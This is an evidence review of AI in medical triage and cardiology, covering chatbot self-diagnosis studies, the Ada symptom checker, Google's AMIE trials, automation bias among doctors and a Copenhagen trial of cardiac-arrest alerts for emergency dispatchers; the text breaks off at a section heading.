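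### Facts that never reach the model

*Medical Misinformation in AI-Assisted Self-Diagnosis* (2025) imitated forgetful users by deleting sentences from medical exam questions. The researchers started with 29 questions that all six assessors agreed GPT-4 had answered correctly, and made 152 versions, each missing one sentence. All six assessors still accepted GPT-4's answer for 92 of these, or 61%. The paper calls the model "robust" because this is just above its 60% threshold, but the answers to the other 39% lost unanimous approval. Disagreement among the assessors may explain some of that loss. The questions are also unlike those a patient would ask. One, for example, is about the statistics of white blood cell counts.

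Doctors ask questions to get missing facts. In a classic outpatient study cited by Hua and colleagues, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. To test whether current chatbots ask questions too, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague, misspelled message and become more worrying in later messages. On 28 July 2026 they ran each case once on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, first with no instructions and then with a short instruction to ask before advising.

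| | No instructions | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan the patient mentioned | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Model wrote a summary to read to a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The models were least careful when the patient's first message sounded harmless. One patient, a 60-year-old man, first mentioned an upset stomach but had new pain in the upper abdomen, which can be a sign of a heart attack. Given no instructions, two of the three models first suggested home care, and one of them recommended a heating pad and ginger tea. When the man wrote that he was going to drink and sleep, OpenAI's model interpreted "drink" as water and approved of small sips, though it warned him against sleeping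 it off. When another patient opened with "chest hurt", all three models immediately listed warning signs and asked questions.

The instruction changed the order of the conversation more reliably than it brought out the decisive fact. In another case, a vomiting patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. Hua and colleagues also ran this case with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the script had the patient mention the skipped injection, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. After the patient mentioned the injection, all the models recognised the danger and advised more urgent care.

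These counts come from four cases, each run once, which is too few to rank the models or show how often they fail. Hua and colleagues point out that the final advice was usually cautious, but a user has to stay in the conversation long enough to receive it. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting patient's first message into ChatGPT itself, the reply included a question about major medical conditions, but only at the end, below long lists of home remedies and warning signs. A sick user who stopped reading at the advice to rest would have missed it.

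### Complete descriptions, and what readers did with the advice

In *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed 600 people in Germany a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada. The advice was based on the full description, and participants did not chat with either system, so they could not leave out facts it needed.

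Ada works differently from a language model. On its help page, the company Ada describes a store of more than 10,000 symptoms and attributes, each with a probability that links it to various conditions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (2022) identifies the method as a Bayesian network, which updates the probability of each condition after every answer. In its simplest form, the rule is:

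new odds = old odds × (how common the symptom is with the condition ÷ how common it is without it)

Suppose 1 in 20 callers with a certain kind of chest pain is having a heart attack, so the odds are 1 to 19. If sweating is four times as common in heart attacks as in the other causes, the odds for a caller who is sweating are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. The program also chooses the questions, so the user does not have to know that sweating matters.

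The counts below follow from the percentages that Kopka and colleagues published.

| Correct choice | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 14 of 22 | 18 of 22 | 15 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| Doctor | 130 of 157 | 131 of 157 | 129 of 154 | 132 of 154 |
| Self-care | 16 of 122 | 45 of 122 | 20 of 123 | 10 of 123 |
| All | 160 of 301 (53.2%) | 194 of 301 (64.5%) | 164 of 299 (54.8%) | 162 of 299 (54.2%) |

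ChatGPT's advice left overall accuracy unchanged because its effects cancelled out. Five more people recognised an emergency, though with only 22 people in that group the rise could be due to chance, and ten fewer recognised a problem they could treat at home. Nearly all of Ada's benefit came from the self-care cases. Someone most worried about missed heart attacks might therefore prefer ChatGPT's result, while a health service with full waiting rooms would prefer Ada's.

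Most participants kept their first choice (83% after reading ChatGPT's advice and 73% after reading Ada's). Of the 50 who changed their minds after ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care. Kopka and colleagues also report how often people accepted correct advice, but those figures are inconsistent. They report that 170 people started with a wrong answer and got correct advice from Ada, even though only 141 people in the Ada group started with a wrong answer.

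The researchers also interviewed 24 other people while they used one of the two systems directly. One had been fairly sure that the case was not urgent, became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first, and settled on more urgent care. Another saw so many possible diagnoses that she said she would see a doctor quickly "before I go crazy". Others accepted advice because it matched their past experience, or dismissed it as generic because it ignored details they had typed in. These reactions had little to do with whether the advice was correct. The interviewees were friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers, so the interviews can show which reactions occur but not how common they are.

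People say they are wary of chatbots' health advice. In a survey by Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, 30 of 63 chatbot users said they had followed the advice, and only 12 had checked it against another source. Both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites. The survey did not establish whether the advice was good, so we can't tell from it whether people were right to ignore it.

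### Why simulated users are a poor substitute

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this, and the simulated users' results did not predict the human participants' results.

A simulated patient usually has the whole case in its instructions and can repeat any part of it accurately. It tends to describe symptoms in language that other models handle well. Unlike some real patients, it doesn't skim long replies, become too frightened to continue, or close the app after the first reassuring paragraph. It also has no prior beliefs about its illness, whereas Kopka and colleagues' interviewees relied heavily on theirs. Telling the simulator to be vague helps with only some of these differences. Hua and colleagues limited theirs to terse replies, but it still answered every question.

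Simulators of depressed patients have a similar weakness. *PSI-Bench* (2026) compared them with human patients and found that they behaved differently, in ways that depended on the model's size and family and on how the researchers had set up the simulation. A company that tests its chatbot on simulated users could therefore get a better or worse result by changing the simulator. Simulations are still a cheap way to find faults, because a chatbot that fails to ask a cooperative simulated patient about diabetes will probably fail to ask a real one.

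### People with their own symptoms

Google has run a much larger study with people who had real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 users of the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, two with standard history-taking questions and two with questions the model chose.

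All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. An answer counted as accurate if the top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported getting from a healthcare provider. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

For 517 participants, clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists. Other clinicians, who did not know who had written each list, judged the chatbot's lists more accurate. This is a fair test of reasoning from a transcript, but it does not show how well doctors do in practice, because the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

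The study suggests that a chatbot can recover much of the information that users leave out if it leads the conversation. All five versions used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already an old model by the time the study ended, so the improvement came from the interview rather than greater medical knowledge. Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford experiment largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from users, which fits their own result. But the Oxford score was based on participants' conclusions and the Fitbit score on the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so a user who read the right diagnosis and dismissed it would have counted as a failure in the Oxford experiment and a success in the Fitbit study.

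The Fitbit results also concern diagnosis rather than the decision to seek care. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, so the accuracy figures omit anyone who stayed home because of a falsely reassuring answer, and those users matter most for safety. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the gap is narrower in getting the facts from users, but very little evidence that it is narrower in what they do next.

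### What patients in Portugal did after using Ada

Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, tracked what patients did after using Ada, which CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, had built into its app. Adults stated what care they planned to seek, answered Ada's questions, read its report and stated their plan again. The app offered bookable services, such as a video consultation, only after this second statement. The researchers checked health records for the next 14 days and sent a survey to those with no recorded visit.

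They could establish what 721 of the 1,470 participants had done. For 717 of them, they also knew the original plan.

| Type of care | Planned before using Ada | What patients did |
|---|---|---|
| Home or pharmacist | 55 (7.7%) | 49 (6.8%) |
| Primary care | 117 (16.3%) | 302 (42.1%) |
| Specialist | 356 (49.7%) | 214 (29.8%) |
| Emergency department | 96 (13.4%) | 152 (21.2%) |
| Unsure | 93 (13.0%) | – |

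Three senior CUF physicians then judged which level of care each non-emergency patient had needed. Of 382 patients, 29.8% had planned appropriate care before using Ada, and 64.4% received it. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI symptom assessment leads people to more appropriate care, but because Ada is a Bayesian questionnaire, it is weak evidence about ChatGPT.

Most of the improvement also came after people had read Ada's report. Among patients who stated a plan both before and after reading it, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3%. In the wider group, plans to see a specialist became slightly more common after the report, but far fewer patients saw one than had planned to. The booking options probably explain much of the improvement, since a same-day appointment with a family doctor is easy to accept. Some patients will also have departed from their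 plans because their symptoms changed. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these causes, as Cotte and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper's table shows emergency visits rising from 96 planned to 152 made, although its discussion credits the pathway with reducing them. The increase is not necessarily bad, since the physicians judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 patients had not originally planned to go. Patients who went to a CUF emergency department were also easier to trace than those who stayed at home, which inflates the share recorded as making emergency visits.

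Of the 96 people who had planned an emergency visit, 37 chose something else. The physicians could assess 29 of them and found that 27 had not needed emergency care. The other two had pneumonia and a suspected wrist fracture. Ada had correctly recommended emergency care to both, but they went to a family doctor and a specialist instead.

The researchers told participants not to use the app in an emergency, so the study provides little evidence about heart attacks. The sample was also highly selected, since CUF invited 33,746 people and the 1,470 who took part had all agreed to share their report with one of its doctors. Patients who stayed at home could not get an appropriateness rating because they had no medical notes. Six of the eleven authors worked for Ada Health, although a CUF statistician independently audited the analysis.

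### A missed warning after a heart procedure

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024, *Wiener klinische Wochenschrift*) describes a case in Switzerland in which a chatbot's answer and the user's wishes combined to delay a diagnosis. A 63-year-old man had catheter ablation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to blood clots. Over the next few days he had brief episodes of double vision. The doctor who had done the procedure called them harmless after-effects, but told him to contact a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back.

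When the symptoms came back, the man suspected a stroke but hoped ChatGPT would offer a less serious explanation so that he could avoid the trip. He asked, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, said it was possible and listed medication, blood pressure and nerve stimulation as causes. He stayed at home after it told him to inform his doctor and added that most such disturbances soon pass.

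About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors found numbness and clumsiness in his left hand, which cleared up within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. Scans showed no permanent damage. They diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the brain's blood supply that often precedes a stroke. They changed his medication and discharged him after two days.

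Saenger and colleagues then tried a different question: "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time ChatGPT said that it could be and told the user not to delay seeking care. The researchers had changed two things at once, stating that the user has the symptom now and naming the disease. The patient had thought of a stroke himself but left it out of his question, and an attentive listener might have asked why he wanted to know.

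The word "caused" in the title is too strong. A doctor had already reassured the man, and he was looking for a reason to stay at home, so he might have waited even without ChatGPT. The reply was closer to a true answer to a badly chosen question than to an erroneous diagnosis, as Saenger and colleagues call it. The comparison of the two wordings is suggestive, though GPT-3.5 could have answered either question differently on another try. The case does show that a patient can read a chatbot's answer and stay at home even though his doctor had told him to seek help from a general practitioner or an emergency department if his symptoms returned. Researchers could test how often this happens by giving volunteers the same history and letting them phrase their own questions.

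One case cannot establish that rate, and more cases of the same kind would not help much. Tanatarova (2026), in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a blood clot in his lung nearly killed him. In October, the family of a Seattle woman who died from epilepsy after reducing her medication sued over the advice she had received. These are allegations. Cases also reach journals and courts because something went wrong, whereas a man whom ChatGPT persuades to call an ambulance in time has no reason to sue, and his doctors may never hear about the chatbot. With hundreds of millions of people asking health questions every week, a chatbot that helped far more patients than it harmed would still regularly produce cases like these.

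## Doctors using language models on cardiac cases

Doctors can check a language model's answer against the patient's record and their own training, which most people cannot do. The model helps only if it adds something the doctor would have missed, and using it is safe only if the doctor notices its errors. Researchers have tested both conditions on cardiac cases, most extensively with AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversation.

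### Adapting AMIE to inherited heart disease

Google trained the first version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on medical questions, real medical dialogues and a growing set of simulated consultations. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2024) then applied AMIE to inherited cardiomyopathies, diseases of the heart muscle that run in families. Few doctors know these diseases well. One of them, hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, thickens the heart muscle and is a leading cause of sudden cardiac death in young adults. An implanted defibrillator can prevent many of these deaths, but more than half of US states have no specialist centre for the disease.

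The researchers did not retrain AMIE for this work. They used the records of nine patients to change how it handled a case. Four patients became worked examples, each with a model assessment by a specialist. On the other five, the researchers tried several ways of prompting AMIE, and a specialist picked the set of answers she or he liked best. The winning method has four steps:

1. AMIE drafts an assessment, with the four worked examples in its prompt.
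2. It searches the web for relevant guidelines.
3. It criticises its draft in the light of what the search found.
4. It writes a revised version.

A hospital could apply the same method to another rare disease with only a few cases. The weakness is in the third step, where the model checks its own output. It will probably miss any mistake that the search results do not contradict.

### Two hundred and four patients at Stanford

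The test cases were 204 consecutive patients of Stanford's centre for inherited cardiovascular disease. AMIE and three general cardiologists from outside Stanford worked from written reports of the patients' ECGs, heart scans, exercise tests and, where available, genetic tests. They had no patient histories or physical examination findings. Each filled in the same form with the likely diagnosis, whether the patient needed a specialist centre, what further information would help, and a management plan.

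Stanford subspecialists then compared the answers without knowing who had written them. They judged each response as a whole and nine parts of it. According to the paper, there were four graders, but Google's account, *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation* (Karthikesalingam and Natarajan, 2024), lists two.

| | AMIE preferred | Cardiologist preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
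| Whole response | 45.1% | 39.7% | 15.2% |
| Questions to ask the patient | 49.5% | 29.9% | 20.6% |
| Further tests | 48.0% | 35.2% | 16.7% |
| Management plan | 47.5% | 34.7% | 17.7% |
| Explanation of whether the disease is genetic | 41.2% | 30.9% | 27.9% |
| Interpretation of genetic results | 38.2% | 28.9% | 30.4% |
| Diagnosis | 32.3% | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| Need for referral | 27.5% | 29.4% | 43.1% |

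AMIE had a statistically significant lead in five of the ten domains, the ones listed in the table between the whole response and the diagnosis. The paper calls the other five "equivalent", which is too strong. For the whole response, the 90% interval runs from a 5-point lead for the cardiologists to a 16-point lead for AMIE, so the data fit a clear lead for AMIE about as well as they fit a tie.

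AMIE did best where a longer answer can include more useful items, such as lists of questions and tests. It had no advantage on the diagnosis or on the referral, which is the triage decision in this setting. The graders found a clinically significant error in 20.6% of AMIE's answers and 10.8% of the cardiologists', a result missing from the paper's abstract.

About 92% of the cardiologists' errors were omissions, such as a missed diagnosis or no plan to screen the family, while about 65% of AMIE's were suggestions of care the patient might not need. Most of these suggestions were for repeat scans and heart monitors, though 9% of AMIE's errors involved invasive procedures. O'Sullivan and colleagues compare AMIE to a sensitive first test and the cardiologist to a specific second one. This comparison holds only if the cardiologist rejects the unnecessary procedures.

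### Revising an answer after reading AMIE's

Two months later, the cardiologists received the same cases with their own answers and AMIE's, and could revise their answers freely. They changed 195 of the 204 answers. The subspecialists preferred the revised answer in 63.7% of cases and the original in 3.4%. Management plans improved most, partly because cardiologists added newer drugs and advice on screening relatives.

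The paper illustrates the potential benefit with the case of a 69-year-old whose scan showed a mildly thickened heart wall and a slight obstruction to the blood leaving the heart. The general cardiologist thought a genetic disease unlikely and saw no need for referral. AMIE's answer listed hypertrophic cardiomyopathy as a suspected diagnosis and recommended a specialist centre, which was closer to the subspecialists' view. Across all 204 cases, however, the graders preferred the revised answer on the referral question in only 6 and saw no difference in the other 198.

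This before-and-after design cannot separate the effect of AMIE from the effect of rereading the case. A cardiologist who rereads a case after two months may notice something new without help, and no group of cardiologists revised their answers without AMIE. The cardiologists also had their first answers in front of them, so they could add to them without removing anything. A grader comparing two nearly identical plans will tend to choose the one with an addition, such as a sentence about testing the patient's children.

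We also can't tell from the design how many of AMIE's errors the cardiologists let through, because the graders counted errors in AMIE's answers and in the original ones, but not in the revised ones. Few answers got worse overall, so O'Sullivan and colleagues infer that the cardiologists disregarded AMIE's errors. But graders can still prefer a revised plan that adds both family screening and an unnecessary scan.

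### The randomised trial

O'Sullivan and colleagues then ran a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an essay on the language people use about AI, reports that nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected cardiomyopathy and were randomly assigned to work with or without AMIE for each patient. According to the registration, CenterWatch's *Large Language Models To Improve the Quality of Care of Cardiology Patients* (2025), two different cardiologists assessed each case, and subspecialists graded both answers blind. AMIE now ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, again with only the nine development cases, and the cardiologists could question it about its assessment.

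The two answers came from different people who each saw the case once, so neither answer benefited from a second look. The graders preferred the assisted answer in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, with a p-value of 0.02, according to a summary by Kent Hospitals. That is 50 cases against 35, with 22 ties. A simple sign test on the 85 cases with a winner would give a p-value of about 0.13, so the strength of the result depends on the statistical method. The margin was much smaller than in the earlier study, where the unassisted answer almost never won. The model and the doctors also differed between the studies, but much of the earlier margin probably came from comparing an answer with its own revision.

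The graders' written comments suggest where the benefit lay. The trial's supplement counts them by type.

| Comments about | Unassisted answers | Answers with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant errors | 22 | 15 |
| Missing content | 30 | 19 |
| – of which missed genetic or family screening | 10 | 5 |
| Unnecessary or inappropriate content | 17 | 17 |

These are counts of remarks, not error rates, and another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the remarks. The counts are consistent with AMIE reminding cardiologists of things they would have left out. But in one assisted answer, the cardiologist missed that the patient had received Adriamycin, a cancer drug that can damage the heart muscle. Another assisted answer mentioned a drug for obstructed blood flow, although the patient had no obstruction.

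### Nine cardiologists, nine experiences

After each assisted case, the cardiologists answered a short questionnaire. The totals here are calculated from the percentages the supplement gives for each cardiologist. They said AMIE helped in 61 of the 107 cases. Nobody timed them, but they thought it saved at least 10% of their time in 54 cases and added at least 10% in 20, and they were unsure about the other 33. They noticed a clinically significant hallucination, meaning an invented fact, in 7 cases and a clinically significant omission in 7.

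Results varied widely between the doctors. One cardiologist reported that AMIE saved time in all 14 of his cases and never hallucinated or left anything out. Another reported a delay in 7 of 10 cases, a significant hallucination in 3 and a significant omission in 3. He may have had harder cases. He may also have checked AMIE's output more carefully, which takes time and turns up errors. If he did, the total of seven hallucinations is a minimum, and other cardiologists saved some of their time by checking less.

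Their most common complaint was length. They also objected that AMIE recommended treatments or urgent referrals before anyone had confirmed a diagnosis, and that it did not change its answer when challenged. It sometimes confused the order of events, for example by combining test results from before and after a heart transplant into a single diagnosis. Seven of the nine had at least one case in which the original images showed something clinically significant that the written report did not mention, an omission that a system reading only the reports cannot correct.

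Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the 2024 study and employed many of its researchers. Stanford led the trial, and its registry entry, copied in DecenTrialz's *Large Language Models To Improve the Quality of Care of Cardiology Patients* (2025), lists Google as collaborating sponsor. The cardiologists worked on past referrals, so their responses did not affect patients' care, and the trial could not measure whether anyone lived longer or avoided a needless procedure. In *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, Schaekermann (2026) reports that Google has since tried AMIE with patients at a primary care clinic.

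### Chest pain on video

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) studied a much more common problem. Fifty US doctors watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt strangely tired and short of breath after a morning walk. The patient now felt fine and doubted it was serious, but had a father who'd had a heart attack in his early sixties. Half the doctors, chosen at random, saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script and ECG.

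The doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about triage, risk and treatment. After answering each of the first two, they read a prepared reply from GPT-4, and after each of the last two, they could ask it their own questions. Each time, they could then change their answer.

| Patient in the video | Correct before GPT-4 | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
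| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

Most of the improvement came from the triage question, which the doctors had answered badly. Only 12% initially chose the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. The rest under-triaged the patient, with 62% choosing low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days and 26% choosing to see the patient again in a week.

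The doctors did better with the Black woman, by 16 points before GPT-4's advice and 15 points after, so the advice did not widen the gap between the two patients. This gap was the reverse of what one might fear. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers, and Goh and colleagues suggest that their participants may have taken more care because a researcher was watching. With 25 doctors in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much each group improved. The patients differed in both race and sex, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

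The equal gains are evidence about the doctors more than about GPT-4. On the first two questions, the doctors read the same prepared reply, so the model could not give one patient worse advice than the other. Omar and colleagues found that a model's advice often changes when researchers change the patient's label in the model's input.

The trial randomized only the choice of video. Every doctor saw GPT-4's advice, so, as in the first AMIE study, some might have corrected their answers without it if they had simply been asked again. GPT-4 also had an easier task. The doctors had to read an ECG with subtle changes, while GPT-4 received a sentence stating that the T waves, one part of the tracing, were inverted or flattened. Goh and colleagues reply that the patient's HEART score is in the moderate range with or without the ECG point. That is a good answer about the score, but a doctor who had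 read the tracing as normal might well change her mind on learning from any source that it was not.

The advice the doctors accepted happened to be correct. When the researchers tried the same prompts on ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead of the emergency department. That advice could have led a doctor who started with the correct answer to abandon it. The trial showed that doctors will change their answers in response to GPT-4's advice, but it did not establish that they can tell when they should.

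### Flaws that surgeons missed at first

Leon, Feng and He tested that ability more directly in *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (*European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, January 2026). Senior cardiac surgeons wrote 15 complex scenarios with reference answers, and five language models responded in free text. A second group of senior surgeons graded the responses without knowing which model wrote each one. They then saw the reference answers and could revise their grades.

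The surgeons changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. On the five dimensions that counted most towards the score, they changed 10.16% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable. The researchers call this "overacceptance" and rank it as the surgeons' most frequent failure in dealing with the models.

The percentages understate the problem in one respect, because they are shares of all ratings, including those of good responses. If, hypothetically, only a fifth of the ratings concerned something seriously wrong, 7.57% of all ratings would be more than a third of that fifth. On the other hand, reading the reference answers may have led the surgeons to mark down reasonable alternatives, since experienced surgeons can defend different operations.

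The models' scores suggest why the surgeons missed flaws. The five models' median score was 0.92 out of 1 for understanding the scenario, but 0.51 for patient safety and 0.55 for avoiding hallucinations. When a reply summarises a difficult case correctly, readers start to trust it before they reach the recommendation. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 0.90 overall and GPT-4 scored 0.67. Newer models have since replaced both. Better models make fewer errors, which also gives readers less reason to check for them.

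### Accepting a machine's wrong advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

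*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to read the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

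Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received advice with errors planted in three cases scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group, a gap of 18.3 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice as large, or 37 points.

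That figure reflects more than automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice. Bad advice misled some doctors, while others merely lacked the good advice that would have helped them. Measuring how far the flawed advice pushed doctors below their unaided level would require a third group with no AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, had a better comparison because it hid the AI's suggestions in some consultations. The system suggested diagnoses by voice while the doctor was still talking to the patient. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see it and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the doctors who agreed with the AI's mistake would therefore probably have made it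 anyway, since the same case can mislead both the doctor and the AI.

Doctors may be slow to learn from experience that an AI system is faulty. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had doctors treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had labelled as either highly sensitive or barely sensitive to a drug. All the patients responded equally well, and the doctors saw the result of every treatment, but they still struggled to learn that the labels were wrong.

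Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a Columbia finding that doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement. In the chest-pain trial and the first AMIE study, doctors committed to an answer before they saw the model's. Displaying the model's opinion at the top of a hospital record would be riskier.

### When help outweighs dependence

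Whether assistance pays off depends on how often the model is right, and on how much its good and bad advice each move the doctor:

net change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

Suppose that right advice raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The 10 is invented, but the 40 is close to the drop that wrong advice caused among the most experienced mammogram readers. A model that is right 90% of the time would then raise the doctor's accuracy by an average of 5 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40). At 80% the two effects cancel out, and at 70% the doctor would do better alone. This calculation treats all errors alike, though one missed heart attack could outweigh many improved follow-up plans.

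In a trial using general medical cases, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found no significant benefit from giving doctors GPT-4 on top of their usual resources. The doctors' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, although GPT-4 scored higher on its own. In a later trial of general cases with 92 doctors, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, those with GPT-4 made significantly better decisions about tests and treatment. This is consistent with the AMIE studies, in which management plans improved far more than diagnoses did. A management plan has many parts that a doctor can forget, so reminders can help more with a plan than with a diagnosis.

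*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises a review of 106 experiments in many fields, which found that people with AI beat people alone in 85% of studies. On average, though, the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions. For a general cardiologist with no specialist within reach, the comparison with people alone is the relevant one, and it favours using the tool. For a hospital deciding whether a doctor's review makes a good model safer, the comparison with the better of the two matters, because the reviewer may overrule correct advice as well as accept bad advice. Medical Economics reports that doctors often distrust algorithms they know to be more accurate, and that endoscopists who had worked with AI appeared to lose some of their own skill. None of the cardiac studies lasted long enough to detect such a loss. A cardiologist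 who relies on AMIE for reminders about family screening may stop remembering it herself, and would then do worse than before whenever the system was unavailable.

The evidence that a machine's advice to doctors can save lives comes from AI systems other than language models. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients in which an AI system read ECGs and alerted the responsible doctor when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference of about seven deaths per thousand patients. The alerts identified which patients to look at again, and the doctors decided on diagnosis and treatment.

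## Tests on live emergency calls and clinic patients

Two randomised trials, one in Denmark and one in Sweden, have tested whether software helps dispatchers with real emergency calls. Both tested earlier machine-learning systems, which produce a probability or a ranking and cannot hold a conversation, rather than LLMs. The trials are still relevant to LLMs because a dispatch service would probably use one in much the same way. The program would process the call and display its advice, and a busy dispatcher would decide whether to follow it. Cardiac arrest would be just as rare, and dispatchers would have the same patience with false alarms. But the trials cannot show how accurate an LLM would be.

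### An alert for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a neural network turned the audio into text, and a second model then classified whether the text suggested a cardiac arrest. The program updated its estimated probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the program could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen, without giving a reason. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert. If they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

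The program processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Its accuracy was almost the same as in an earlier test on recorded calls. In that test, Blomberg and colleagues also found that the program took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 seconds for dispatchers.

To test whether the program's alerts helped, the researchers randomised the calls in which it suspected a cardiac arrest, showing dispatchers the alert in half of them and hiding it in the rest. The main analysis covered the calls in which the patient really was in cardiac arrest.

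| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers did better in both groups than their overall 77.5% because the trial included only arrests that the program had flagged, which were probably the more obvious ones. The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have been a gain of only 9.5. The 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the counts, runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. A gain of 7 points would have prevented most of the misses in these calls, so the trial does not prove that the alert was useless.

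The alert seems to have had little influence on the dispatchers. In 22 calls, a correct alert was on the screen, but the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. On average, dispatchers who could see the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared. When the system hid it, they did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Blomberg and colleagues think dispatchers lacked confidence in the program, and wrote that they should have provided more training.

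Dispatchers recognised more than 90% of these arrests but began CPR instructions in fewer than two-thirds. Instructions were not always necessary or possible, because some callers were health professionals and others could not reach the patient. Even so, an alert that only improves recognition cannot remove other obstacles to starting CPR.

### Why most of the alerts were false

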